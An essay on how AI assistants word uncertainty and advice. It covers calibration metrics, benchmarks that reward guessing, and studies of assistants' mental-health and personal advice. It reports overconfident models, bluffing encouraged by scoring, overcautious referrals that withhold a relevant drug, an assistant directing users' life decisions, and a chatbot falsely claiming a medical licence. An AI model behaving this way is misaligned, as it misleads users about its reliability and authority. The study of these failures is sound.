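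Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that adding a range to a word doesn't make it precise. A customer who could gain 100 euros or lose 300 by buying a new sofa needs the chance of gaining to be above 75% before she buys. She can't tell from "Likely (55–80%)" whether it is.

Phrases that convey similar odds can also lead readers to focus on opposite outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". In one experiment with 481 people in Britain, readers put the two at 24% and 19%. But when asked to complete a sentence giving a reason, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". Those who read "unlikely" were also more than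 twice as likely to think the scientist who said it was disagreeing with colleagues. In another experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% had a similar effect to "a small possibility".

So "There is a small chance that the warehouse will refuse the sofa" encourages the customer to plan for a refusal, which she might disregard if she read "The warehouse is unlikely to refuse the sofa." The first wording is better if a refusal would leave her with a hired van and nowhere to take the sofa. But the evidence that positive wording changes how people feel about a risk is mixed. In the experiment that included the numerical range, all the wordings caused about the same level of concern.

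### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

A shop might worry that its assistant will look incompetent if it admits doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry with official statistics. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

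Trust in the figure averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers fell slightly with the vague sentence but not with the range. A second experiment found no loss of trust in the writers with either.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues ran a similar test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). The range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, and the vague sentence lowered both. In a further study, a range also had little effect when the figures were predictions.

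Trust fell when a whole sentence announced uncertainty without saying how much. This doesn't mean that a word like "probably" reduces trust, and Kerr and colleagues cite earlier work in which single words like "about" made no difference. The experiments also concerned official figures, and people may judge an assistant's hedges differently. Still, the results suggest that a shop can admit doubt more safely by saying "Collection will take 5 to 8 days" than by saying "Collection times are uncertain".

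### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

An assistant may give the same probability based on different evidence. It may put the chance that a warehouse will accept a sofa without packaging at 60% because the warehouse accepted 600 of the last 1,000 such sofas, or because the assistant has a vague impression of how warehouses operate.

ICD 203 separates likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes how good the analyst's sources and reasoning are. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. The rule grew out of confusion among readers. According to a paper by the National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence staff, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, but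 senior officials still complained that they couldn't follow sentences that mixed the two scales. The order to separate them came in 2013 and was added to the directive in 2015.

The climate panel instead rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. It should normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high, and it must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that it doesn't know. An assistant that answers "50-50" whenever it has no information breaks that rule, because a customer would take the answer for an estimate.

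The strength of the evidence matters most when the customer can wait. Suppose the shop would owe her 200 of the 300 euros she stands to lose. At 60%, buying the new sofa now gains her 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20 euros on average. If a call could settle the question first, she would buy only when the answer was yes and gain 0.6 × 100, or 60 euros on average, so the call is worth up to 40 euros to her. She may well learn of a rule that settles the matter if the 60% comes from a vague impression, but she may learn nothing new if it comes from 1,000 past returns and the outcome depends on which driver turns up.

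Separating the two scales hasn't ended the confusion. The National Intelligence University's paper finds that the same factors affect both, and that analysts seem to default to "moderate" confidence. It gives an invented example of a nonsensical pairing, in which analysts judge with "low confidence" that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. An assistant can avoid the problem by naming its evidence instead of giving a confidence label. The customer learns more from "I'm going by how furniture warehouses usually work" than from "low confidence".

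### Calibration and its scores

A single false statement doesn't show that "80% sure" was the wrong confidence, since 20% of such statements should be false. The confidence can be tested over many answers. An assistant is *calibrated* if, at each level of confidence, the share of its statements that are true equals that confidence. For example, 80% of the statements it marks "80% sure" should be true.

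Suppose the shop's assistant gives ten answers about sofas, marks each "80% sure", and six are right. Its accuracy is 60%, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 percentage points.

A common measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), averages such gaps over all levels of confidence. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |*a*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

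where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *n* is the total number, *a*ₖ is the share of the group that proved right and *s*ₖ is its average stated confidence. Here there is only one group, so the ECE is 10/10 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.2. A perfect result is 0.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*q*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

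Here *q*ᵢ is the confidence stated for answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Each of the six right answers adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the four wrong ones adds (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. The total is 2.8, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.28. If the assistant had said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. If it had said 50% each time, which amounts to claiming no knowledge, it would still have done better, with a score of 0.25.

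The Brier score rewards an assistant for stating its confidence honestly. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the assistant states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

Ten answers are too few to show that the assistant is overconfident. If each answer had an 80% chance of being right, the assistant would still get six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. Luck would be an unlikely explanation for 60 right out of 100, because a score that low would happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

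### Calibrated but uninformative

An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Assistant A marks every answer "60% sure". Assistant B marks 50 answers "90% sure" and gets 45 of them right, then marks the other 50 "30% sure" and gets 15 right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.

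Suppose customers with the same 75% threshold use these answers to decide whether to buy a new sofa. With assistant A, they never act, so they gain nothing. With assistant B, they act on the 50 answers marked "90% sure". They gain 100 euros 45 times and lose 300 euros five times, for a total gain of 3,000 euros.

Researchers measure this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1. Assistant A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and Assistant B scores 0.81. B also has the better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.24 for A.

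The opposite fault is easier to repair. If an assistant said "60% sure" whenever it was right and "55% sure" whenever it was wrong, its calibration would be poor but its AUROC would be 1. A shop that noticed the pattern could treat "60% sure" as right and "55% sure" as wrong. This kind of fix wouldn't work for assistant A, because it gives every answer the same mark.

Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. An assistant may look calibrated across all sofas while being too confident about clearance sofas and not confident enough about ordinary ones. It would then consistently mislead customers with clearance sofas.

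### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every candidate. Developers can use these probabilities to estimate the model's confidence. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the chance of producing exactly that answer is their product, 0.36. Multiplying makes longer answers look less certain, so researchers usually take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.6 (the square root of 0.36). *Perplexity*, a standard measure, is one divided by that mean.

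This method's main weakness is that it measures confidence in the wording. The model splits probability between "45 days" and "a month and a half", although they give the customer nearly the same answer. A variant called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true and reading the probability of the token "true". But both methods need access to token probabilities, which commercial services usually hide.

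Anyone can instead measure agreement among repeated answers, as Liu and Cohan did. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread as −Σ *g*ₖ ln *g*ₖ, where *g*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If all ten answers say 45 days, the entropy is 0. If eight say 45 days and two say 30, it is about 0.5, and an even split gives about 0.69. The method takes several times as much compute as a single answer, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently. For example, a model that learned last year's returns policy may give the old limit in all ten answers.

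Asking the model to state its confidence as a number or telling it to hedge takes the least compute. Developers can also train a model to express the confidence estimated with a method that takes more compute. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how much a small model's answers varied in meaning, then trained it on answers hedged to match. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of general-knowledge questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on a harder set, where its calibration barely improved.

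Without such training, a model's hedges have little connection to its internal signals. The model learns when to write "I think" from text by people, who hedge out of politeness, habit and caution as well as doubt. Training on people's ratings then pushes the model toward answers that sound sure, and can also distort its internal probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely after it.

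Some of the clearest evidence that hedges follow custom comes from comparing languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave models the same multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked them to say how sure they were. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about 77% of the time in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin. Yet 59% of its expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak, like "I think", while 80% in Mandarin were strong, like "I am 100% sure". This fits how Japanese and Mandarin speakers tend to write, but it means that the model sounded less sure in Japanese despite being about as accurate. Among the strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. Bilingual readers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, but they didn't fully correct for such differences.

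### How well recent models hedge

A tester has to turn hedges into numbers before scoring them. Tao and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 write answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 of these answers and had five people rate each from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded. They discarded ratings too far from the average for the intended level and kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings.

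They also trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. But the filtering removed about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Some of those came from careless workers, and others probably reflected honest disagreement like that Kent found among his colleagues. The program therefore predicts an average reader's judgement of expressions that people mostly agree on. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

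With this program they tested how well models' hedges matched their accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and then with a request for a numerical confidence. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, number | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, number |
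|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

When asked plainly, all four models had a gap of about 50 points or more between how sure they sounded and how often they were right. GPT-5's ordinary wording was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An instruction to hedge greatly changed Claude Sonnet 4's answers but had almost no effect on GPT-5's. GPT-5's numerical confidence ratings were much more informative than its words, while Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative and its numbers were useless. A shop therefore has to test whether words or numbers work better for the model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

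The gaps would be smaller on easier questions. GPT-5 mini got about 20% of the SimpleQA questions right and nearly 60% of those in another set, NQ-Open. Its gap with a plain question was 0.48 on SimpleQA and 0.25 on NQ-Open. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer before answering also improved its hedges. All of these models date from 2025, so their successors may do better. But good results on trivia may not carry over to returns, because Liu and Cohan (2026) found that the confidence behind a hedge shifts with the subject.

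### Tests that reward guessing

Models may sound surer than they should partly because of how developers test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by OpenAI researchers in September 2025, argues that most popular tests encourage bluffing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". A developer that picks and tunes its models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

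OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* at 75%, the same threshold as for the customer deciding about the new sofa, a wrong answer loses three points.

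The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. The same paper argues that errors begin earlier, when a model trains on text that mentions many facts too rarely for the model to learn them reliably. If so, tests would explain only why later training fails to teach the model to admit its ignorance. A model might also learn to guess only in tests, just as a student can guess in an exam and still admit doubt to a friend. Claude Sonnet 4's response to a simple instruction suggests that at least some models can hedge well but don't by default.

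A penalty also can't give a model the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that lacks this ability can respond only by refusing more often indiscriminately, so it will withhold right answers along with wrong ones.

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that people would abandon an assistant that often admitted it didn't know, and that estimating confidence properly would make each answer more expensive. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to prefer confident guesses, whatever the tests reward. But his argument applies less to an assistant that gives its best guess and says how sure it is, because people still get an answer.

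The proposed penalty also has this weakness, since it sorts responses into answers and refusals and gives no credit for a clearly marked guess. Test designers could instead require a confidence level with each answer and grade it with the Brier score. A model would then do best by stating its real chance of being right, whether 40% or 95%, and people with different amounts at stake could each set their own threshold for relying on an answer.

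### Wording the guess about the packaging

An assistant that has found nothing about packaging in the shop's policy could write: "The warehouse will probably accept the sofa without its packaging. The shop's policy doesn't mention packaging, so I'm going by how furniture warehouses usually work. The warehouse can confirm before you hire a van." This wording separates the likelihood from the evidence, as ICD 203 requires, and tells the customer who might know.

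An assistant should hedge only the part of its answer that is a guess. "I think you have 45 days and don't need the packaging" makes the 45-day policy sound doubtful and the guess about packaging sound better founded than it is. If the assistant hedges every sentence, the customer can't tell which ones to check, just as she can't with assistant A.

A number belongs in the answer only if somebody has compared the assistant's earlier numbers with what happened. The shop could do this by recording each guess about returns along with the warehouse's decision. Until it has enough records, "70% sure" wrongly suggests that somebody has measured how often such guesses are right.

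Those records could also give the customer a better guide to her chances than the model's own estimate of its confidence. The assistant could say "Last year the warehouse accepted 180 of the 240 sofas that came back without packaging", which suggests a 75% chance of acceptance and relies on figures the shop can vouch for. It could add "so there is about one chance in four that it will refuse yours", which makes the possibility of a refusal harder to overlook. The record may still mislead her if her sofa is unusual, for instance if most of the 240 were small and hers is a corner unit, so the assistant should mention any such difference it knows about.

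## Suggestions, advice and instructions

Suppose a customer's sofa has legs that unscrew, and she knows that the warehouse refuses about one unpackaged sofa in four. She still has to decide what to do. The furniture shop's assistant can leave the decision to her or try to influence it, with anything from a passing idea to an order.

| Kind | Example | What it asks of her | If she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
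| Suggestion | "You could take the legs off" | To consider an option | Nothing follows |
| Recommendation | "I'd take the legs off, because your hallway is narrow" | To prefer that option unless she knows a reason against it | She may have a harder job |
| Professional advice | "Don't lift it with that back", from a physiotherapist who has examined her | To trust a qualified person's judgement of her own case | She takes the risk herself |
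| Instruction | "Take the legs off, or the driver will leave the sofa" | To do it, whatever she thinks of the reasons | The shop may refuse the return |

If an AI assistant writes "Take the legs off before Friday" to a customer returning a sofa, the grammar doesn't show whether this is a handy tip or a condition of the refund. She may lose 600 euros if she mistakes a condition for a tip, while the opposite mistake wastes half an hour. The assistant can prevent both mistakes by adding the reason, such as "The driver won't accept a sofa with its legs on" or "It will go through the door more easily".

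Suggestions, recommendations and professional advice all leave the decision to the person receiving them. The philosopher David Gauthier wrote in *Practical Reasoning* (1963) that an adviser helps with someone else's decision, and that a speaker who tries to impose a decision has stopped advising.

Professional advice also comes with legal duties. Laby points out in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* that courts treat lawyers, doctors and investment advisers as fiduciaries, people who must put the client's interests first, even though many of them don't control the client's money or affairs. A general-purpose assistant can write the same sentence as the physiotherapist, but it hasn't examined the customer's back and has no professional licence that could be revoked.

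### An authority on something and an authority over someone

In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma distinguishes epistemic authority, such as a law professor's, which concerns what to believe, from practical authority, such as a judge's, which concerns what to do.

The best-known account of practical authority is Joseph Raz's, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz imagines two people who ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute. The arbitrator should base the decision on reasons that already apply to them, such as who damaged what, and they should then act on the decision instead of those reasons. If one of them weighed the decision alongside the original reasons, he would count those reasons twice, and the arbitration would not have settled the dispute. Raz calls this *pre-emption*, meaning that a directive replaces the hearer's own weighing of the reasons it was meant to reflect.

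According to Raz, the normal way to justify such authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons that apply to them if they follow its directives than if they judge for themselves. He later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises this last condition, which she takes to require reliable beliefs about legitimacy.

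An assistant can be an authority on a subject if it is right about it more often than the person asking, but that person needs evidence of this, and an assistant's reliability varies by subject. For example, a shop's records might show that its assistant is reliable about returns, but they wouldn't show whether it is reliable about back injuries.

Raz's account makes it harder to settle whether an assistant can have authority over a user. Read simply, his justification would give an assistant authority over anyone who would do better by obeying it. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that this is the wrong kind of reason. He agrees that genuine directives pre-empt other reasons, but denies that a person gains authority over others just because they would do better by treating that person's directives as authoritative. This seems right about assistants.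 If an assistant always knows which size of van is best for a user, she would be foolish to ignore it, but it has no standing to complain if she does. A shop can set conditions for a voluntary return, and its assistant can pass them on. The shop has no such power over what she eats or whom she lives with, so an imperative from its assistant on those subjects is at most advice.

### Advice as an invitation to trust

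*Advising as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) explains how advice can give someone a reason to act without being an order. An adviser invites the hearer to trust her judgement about what he should do, and speaks out of care for him. Hinchman thinks the hearer can reasonably accept this invitation by default, provided there is evidence that the adviser isn't acting purely out of self-interest and no good evidence that she is untrustworthy. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) gives a parallel account of telling someone a fact. A directive in Raz's sense is supposed to settle the matter whether or not the hearer trusts the speaker personally, whereas advice in Hinchman's sense works only if he accepts the invitation.

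The shop's assistant may not meet the condition about motives. If it advises the customer to keep the sofa and take a 10% discount, the shop saves the cost of a return. The assistant may have no motives of its own, so the relevant motives are those of the companies that built and deployed it. Hinchman allows for mixed motives, so the shop's interest doesn't rule out trust, but the customer needs to know about that interest.

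Hinchman also remarks that if a near-stranger's advice presumes intimate knowledge of someone's daily life, that alone is evidence that the adviser is untrustworthy. An assistant that reads ten messages about a user's husband and tells her to leave him is in much the same position.

Sometimes a speaker only passes on another person's judgement. Hinchman sets these cases aside because the speaker isn't inviting anyone to trust her own view of what to do. An assistant that repeats a medical guideline should therefore name the guideline, so that the user knows whose judgement she would be trusting.

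### Strength of recommendation and certainty of evidence

"I strongly recommend it" can mean that the evidence is good or that the choice is clear. Writers of medical guidelines separate the two with a system called GRADE, which the World Health Organization and many medical societies use. A panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment, considering the balance of benefits and harms, patients' values and the cost. "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, which nearly all informed patients would follow. "We suggest" marks a weak one, which most would follow but many would not, so the doctor should talk it over with each patient.

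Weak evidence can support a strong recommendation. In 2006 a WHO panel strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the quality of the evidence as very low. No trial had tested the drug on patients with that virus, so the panel relied on indirect evidence such as studies of seasonal flu. But the disease had killed more than half of known patients, there was no better treatment, and the drug's side effects were minor by comparison.

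The same reasoning applies to small decisions. Suppose the assistant recommends photographing the sofa before the driver takes it. The photographs take the customer a minute, worth perhaps one euro, and would save her 600-euro refund if the shop later claimed she had damaged the sofa. Her gain *G* is then 599 and her loss *L* is 1, so the photographs are worth taking if the chance of such a dispute is above *L* / (*G* + *L*), or 1/600. The assistant can therefore recommend them firmly even if it has no idea whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

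A recommendation can also be weak when the evidence for it is good. The assistant may be almost certain that a leather sofa outlasts a fabric one, but it should suggest leather rather than tell customers to buy it, because their tastes and budgets differ.

GRADE doesn't stop panels from recommending too firmly. In 2014 Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were probably justified, as with bird flu, but GRADE's designers meant such pairings to be exceptions. Outsiders could see the mismatch because GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A single phrase like "strongly recommended" would have hidden it.

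Internet standards, which tell engineers how to make their systems work together, use set words to show how strong a requirement is. In RFC 2119 (1997), Scott Bradner defined MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an engineer to do otherwise for a good reason, after weighing the consequences, and MAY means that something is optional. A 2017 update clarified that the words have these special meanings only in capitals. None of them indicates how good the evidence for a requirement is, and some requirements don't depend on evidence. For instance, two computers must send the parts of a number in the same order, even if either order would work equally well.

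Bradner also told authors to use such words sparingly, only where they are needed to make systems work together or to prevent harm. An assistant could similarly write "must" only when something definite depends on it, such as a refund, compliance with the law or someone's safety. It can't count on users to know the finer definitions. "Should" introduces a recommendation in the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, a near-requirement in an internet standard, and often just an opinion in conversation.

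### How assistants phrase advice now

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) audited the mental-health advice of 41 models from eight developers. The audit used 19 short cases, most of them about a condition such as depression or insomnia. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a loved one, or a person described themselves. Each version was paired with each of five questions, which were either open questions about what the model would recommend or questions about a particular type of treatment. Every model answered each combination three times, giving 35,055 answers.

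Of these answers, 85% included a recommendation to see a professional, and 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was otherwise unqualified to give medical advice. Both were less common when the asker wrote as a clinician. The recommendation appeared in 66% of those answers, compared with 95% of answers to caregivers and patients, and the disclaimer appeared in 6%, compared with 14%. Use of the disclaimer varied widely between models, with twenty-one including it in fewer than 2% of their answers and Qwen 3.5 Plus including it in 91%.

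An AI judge counted the referrals. On a sample that people also checked, it reported referrals in 85% of answers and the human coders in 74%, so the overall figure may be too high. The difference between clinicians and others may be partly due to missing diagnoses. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, but the other versions named it in only six or seven.

The content of the advice also varied with who was asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When asked specifically about medication, they recommended it to all three groups about equally often, in 79% to 91% of answers. A patient who didn't know to ask about medication was therefore much less likely to hear of lisdexamfetamine.

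Models often attached conditions to using the treatments they named. For example, nearly all the answers that mentioned certain antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder presented them as an addition when the first treatment isn't enough. But models seldom gave readers a useful indication of how good the evidence was. Of the answers about therapy, 47% described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% described one as the "gold standard", usually without naming a guideline or regulator. The evidence behind an "evidence-based" treatment can be of high or low certainty, so the phrase gives a patient less information than a GRADE rating would.

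Flathers and colleagues sent each model a single question through a developer's interface, without the instructions or conversation history that consumer products add. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) instead examined real use, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai during one week of December 2025. Anthropic did most of the work. A model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by making a personal decision for the user.

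Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness, but less than 1% of those about software. In conversations with potential to distort value judgements, the assistant most often judged someone's character, and next most often gave prescriptive advice, such as "you must leave" or "block them". In conversations with potential to distort actions, it often wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes with instructions on timing, and less often gave outright commands.

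Many of these users had asked questions like "what should I do", and few pushed back against the answers. Some treated the assistant as a mentor or even a master, giving it authority over them that it had no right to. Users showed signs of having acted against their own values in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations. Some of them regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted and made remarks like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a decision seldom return to the same chat to mention it.

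The two sets of findings are compatible. A model can refer a user to a professional in its first answer and still be telling them what to do in their love life by the fiftieth message, so testing with single questions would miss much of the problem.

### False claims to a licence

People trust a doctor's advice partly because a licence shows that someone has checked the doctor's training and can punish malpractice. An AI assistant that claims to have a licence therefore misrepresents what oversight it has, even if its advice is sound.

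Pennsylvania announced in May 2026 that it had sued Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. An investigator had found a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). The state alleges that the chatbot claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. When asked whether it could assess someone for antidepressants, the chatbot answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor" (Engadget, *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). The state asked the court to stop the company under Pennsylvania's existing law against practising medicine without a licence. Texas has also investigated Character.AI over chatbots posing as mental-health professionals.

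Emilie's description reads like the opening of a role-play, but someone who asks about their own symptoms may want a real answer, and people use licence numbers to check that a doctor is real.

California has passed a law aimed at such claims. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends existing bans on the false use of health professionals' titles to companies that develop or deploy an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or functions. It also prohibits any wording that implies that a licensed human is providing the system's advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can seek court orders. The California Board of Psychology reads the ban as covering clinical terminology that could lead a consumer to believe that the AI is acting as a licensed psychologist. A plain explanation of panic disorder shouldn't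 create that belief, but it may be hard to tell whether a long, therapy-like conversation does.

A New York bill would cover lawyers as well as many health and other professions. As introduced in April 2025, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have let users sue companies for damages if their chatbots gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a person. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that the bill holds chatbots to the standard that already applies to people who pretend to have a licence. Critics replied that it covered much more than pretending to be licensed. The Business Council's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) asked lawmakers to limit it to systems that claim or imply that they are licensed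 professionals.

The New York State Senate largely did so in May 2026. The amended bill forbids companies to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious, in a way that would be illegal for a person. It replaces private lawsuits with action by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It protects a company if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but couldn't escape liability by doing so. This makes sense because a general notice about AI doesn't cancel a specific claim to be a psychiatrist.

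The bill is not law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the Assembly's version had reached its third reading, and neither house had recorded a final vote. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends at the end of 2026. New York's governor signed a separate chatbot law in October 2026, which is meant to protect children.

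California's law and the amended New York bill regulate who an assistant claims to be, but not most of the advice it gives. Neither clearly prohibits an assistant that claims no professional title from telling a user to stop taking her tablets as firmly as a doctor would.

### Whether advice should be firm

Some people who ask an assistant about their health can't afford a professional or would wait months for one. "See a professional" may be useless to them, and advice hedged until it recommends nothing doesn't help them. For example, in the binge-eating answers, twenty of the models that Flathers and colleagues tested never volunteered lisdexamfetamine to patients, although the same models rated it 2.2 on average for those patients on a scale from −3 to 3. People with a doctor could hear about the drug anyway, so this caution does the most harm to those without one.

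A referral that appears in 95% of answers is also a poor signal. Unless its wording varies with the urgency, readers can't tell from it whether they need help tonight or can wait a month.

There is a good argument for some of this caution. Lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant, and models rated it a bad choice for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. Patients with some of these conditions may also describe episodes of uncontrolled eating, and Flathers and colleagues didn't test whether a model could tell the conditions apart from a patient's account. The drug also requires a prescription, so models are right to refer patients to a doctor, but they should name the drug when they do, because "ask a doctor about lisdexamfetamine" is useful advice as well as a referral.

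The other objection to firm advice is that even correct advice displaces the user's judgement. A user who sends a breakup message word for word has let the assistant choose what to say, and perhaps whether to say it. Users' satisfaction is little reassurance, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But as the same researchers stress, deferring to someone isn't a harm in itself. People defer to pharmacists every day, and experts are useful largely because they save others the work of judging.

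Raz's condition about deciding for oneself helps to separate the cases. If the customer writes that her sofa is smouldering, the assistant should tell her to get out and call the fire brigade, because her safety matters far more than deciding for herself. If she asks whether to sell the sofa her mother left her, the assistant knows little about what it means to her, and the choice has little value unless she makes it herself. The assistant can state facts firmly, such as what similar sofas sell for, and leave the decision to her.

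Many questions about health and relationships involve both facts the assistant should state clearly and decisions that belong to the user. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner who hits her needs to be told clearly that she may be in danger, and needs the number of a free helpline. She still decides whether and when to leave, and the assistant can help by explaining the risks of each option and asking what she needs to be safe.

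## Disclaimers and the people an AI's statement is about

An AI assistant's answer can also harm someone outside the conversation. Suppose the customer with the sofa is thinking of hiring a local removal man and asks the furniture shop's assistant whether he steals from customers. It answers, "Yes, he has a conviction for theft." This is false, but because of it she hires somebody else. She may have noticed the line under the chat window that reads "AI can make mistakes", but the removal man never saw it and doesn't know why he lost the job.

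That line is a disclaimer, a general notice that an assistant's answers may be wrong. If it belongs to terms of use that the customer accepted, it may limit what she can claim from the shop. Those terms can't limit what the removal man can claim, because he never agreed to them. The disclaimer could still weaken his claim if it changes how she understands the answer, because the answer damages his reputation only with people who take it as information about him.

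### The reasonable reader

People can sue for *defamation* when a false statement harms their reputation. In the United States, they generally have to show that the statement presented something as fact, that it reached at least one other person, and that the speaker was at fault. A private person usually only has to show that the speaker was careless, while a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

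Courts decide what a statement means by how a reasonable reader would understand it, much as they decide whether a message amounts to an offer. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes Georgia's version of the test, under which a reader must be able to understand the statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". German courts look for the meaning an unbiased and sensible audience would find, and they consider the surrounding circumstances only if that audience could see them. Neither test depends on what the speaker intended.

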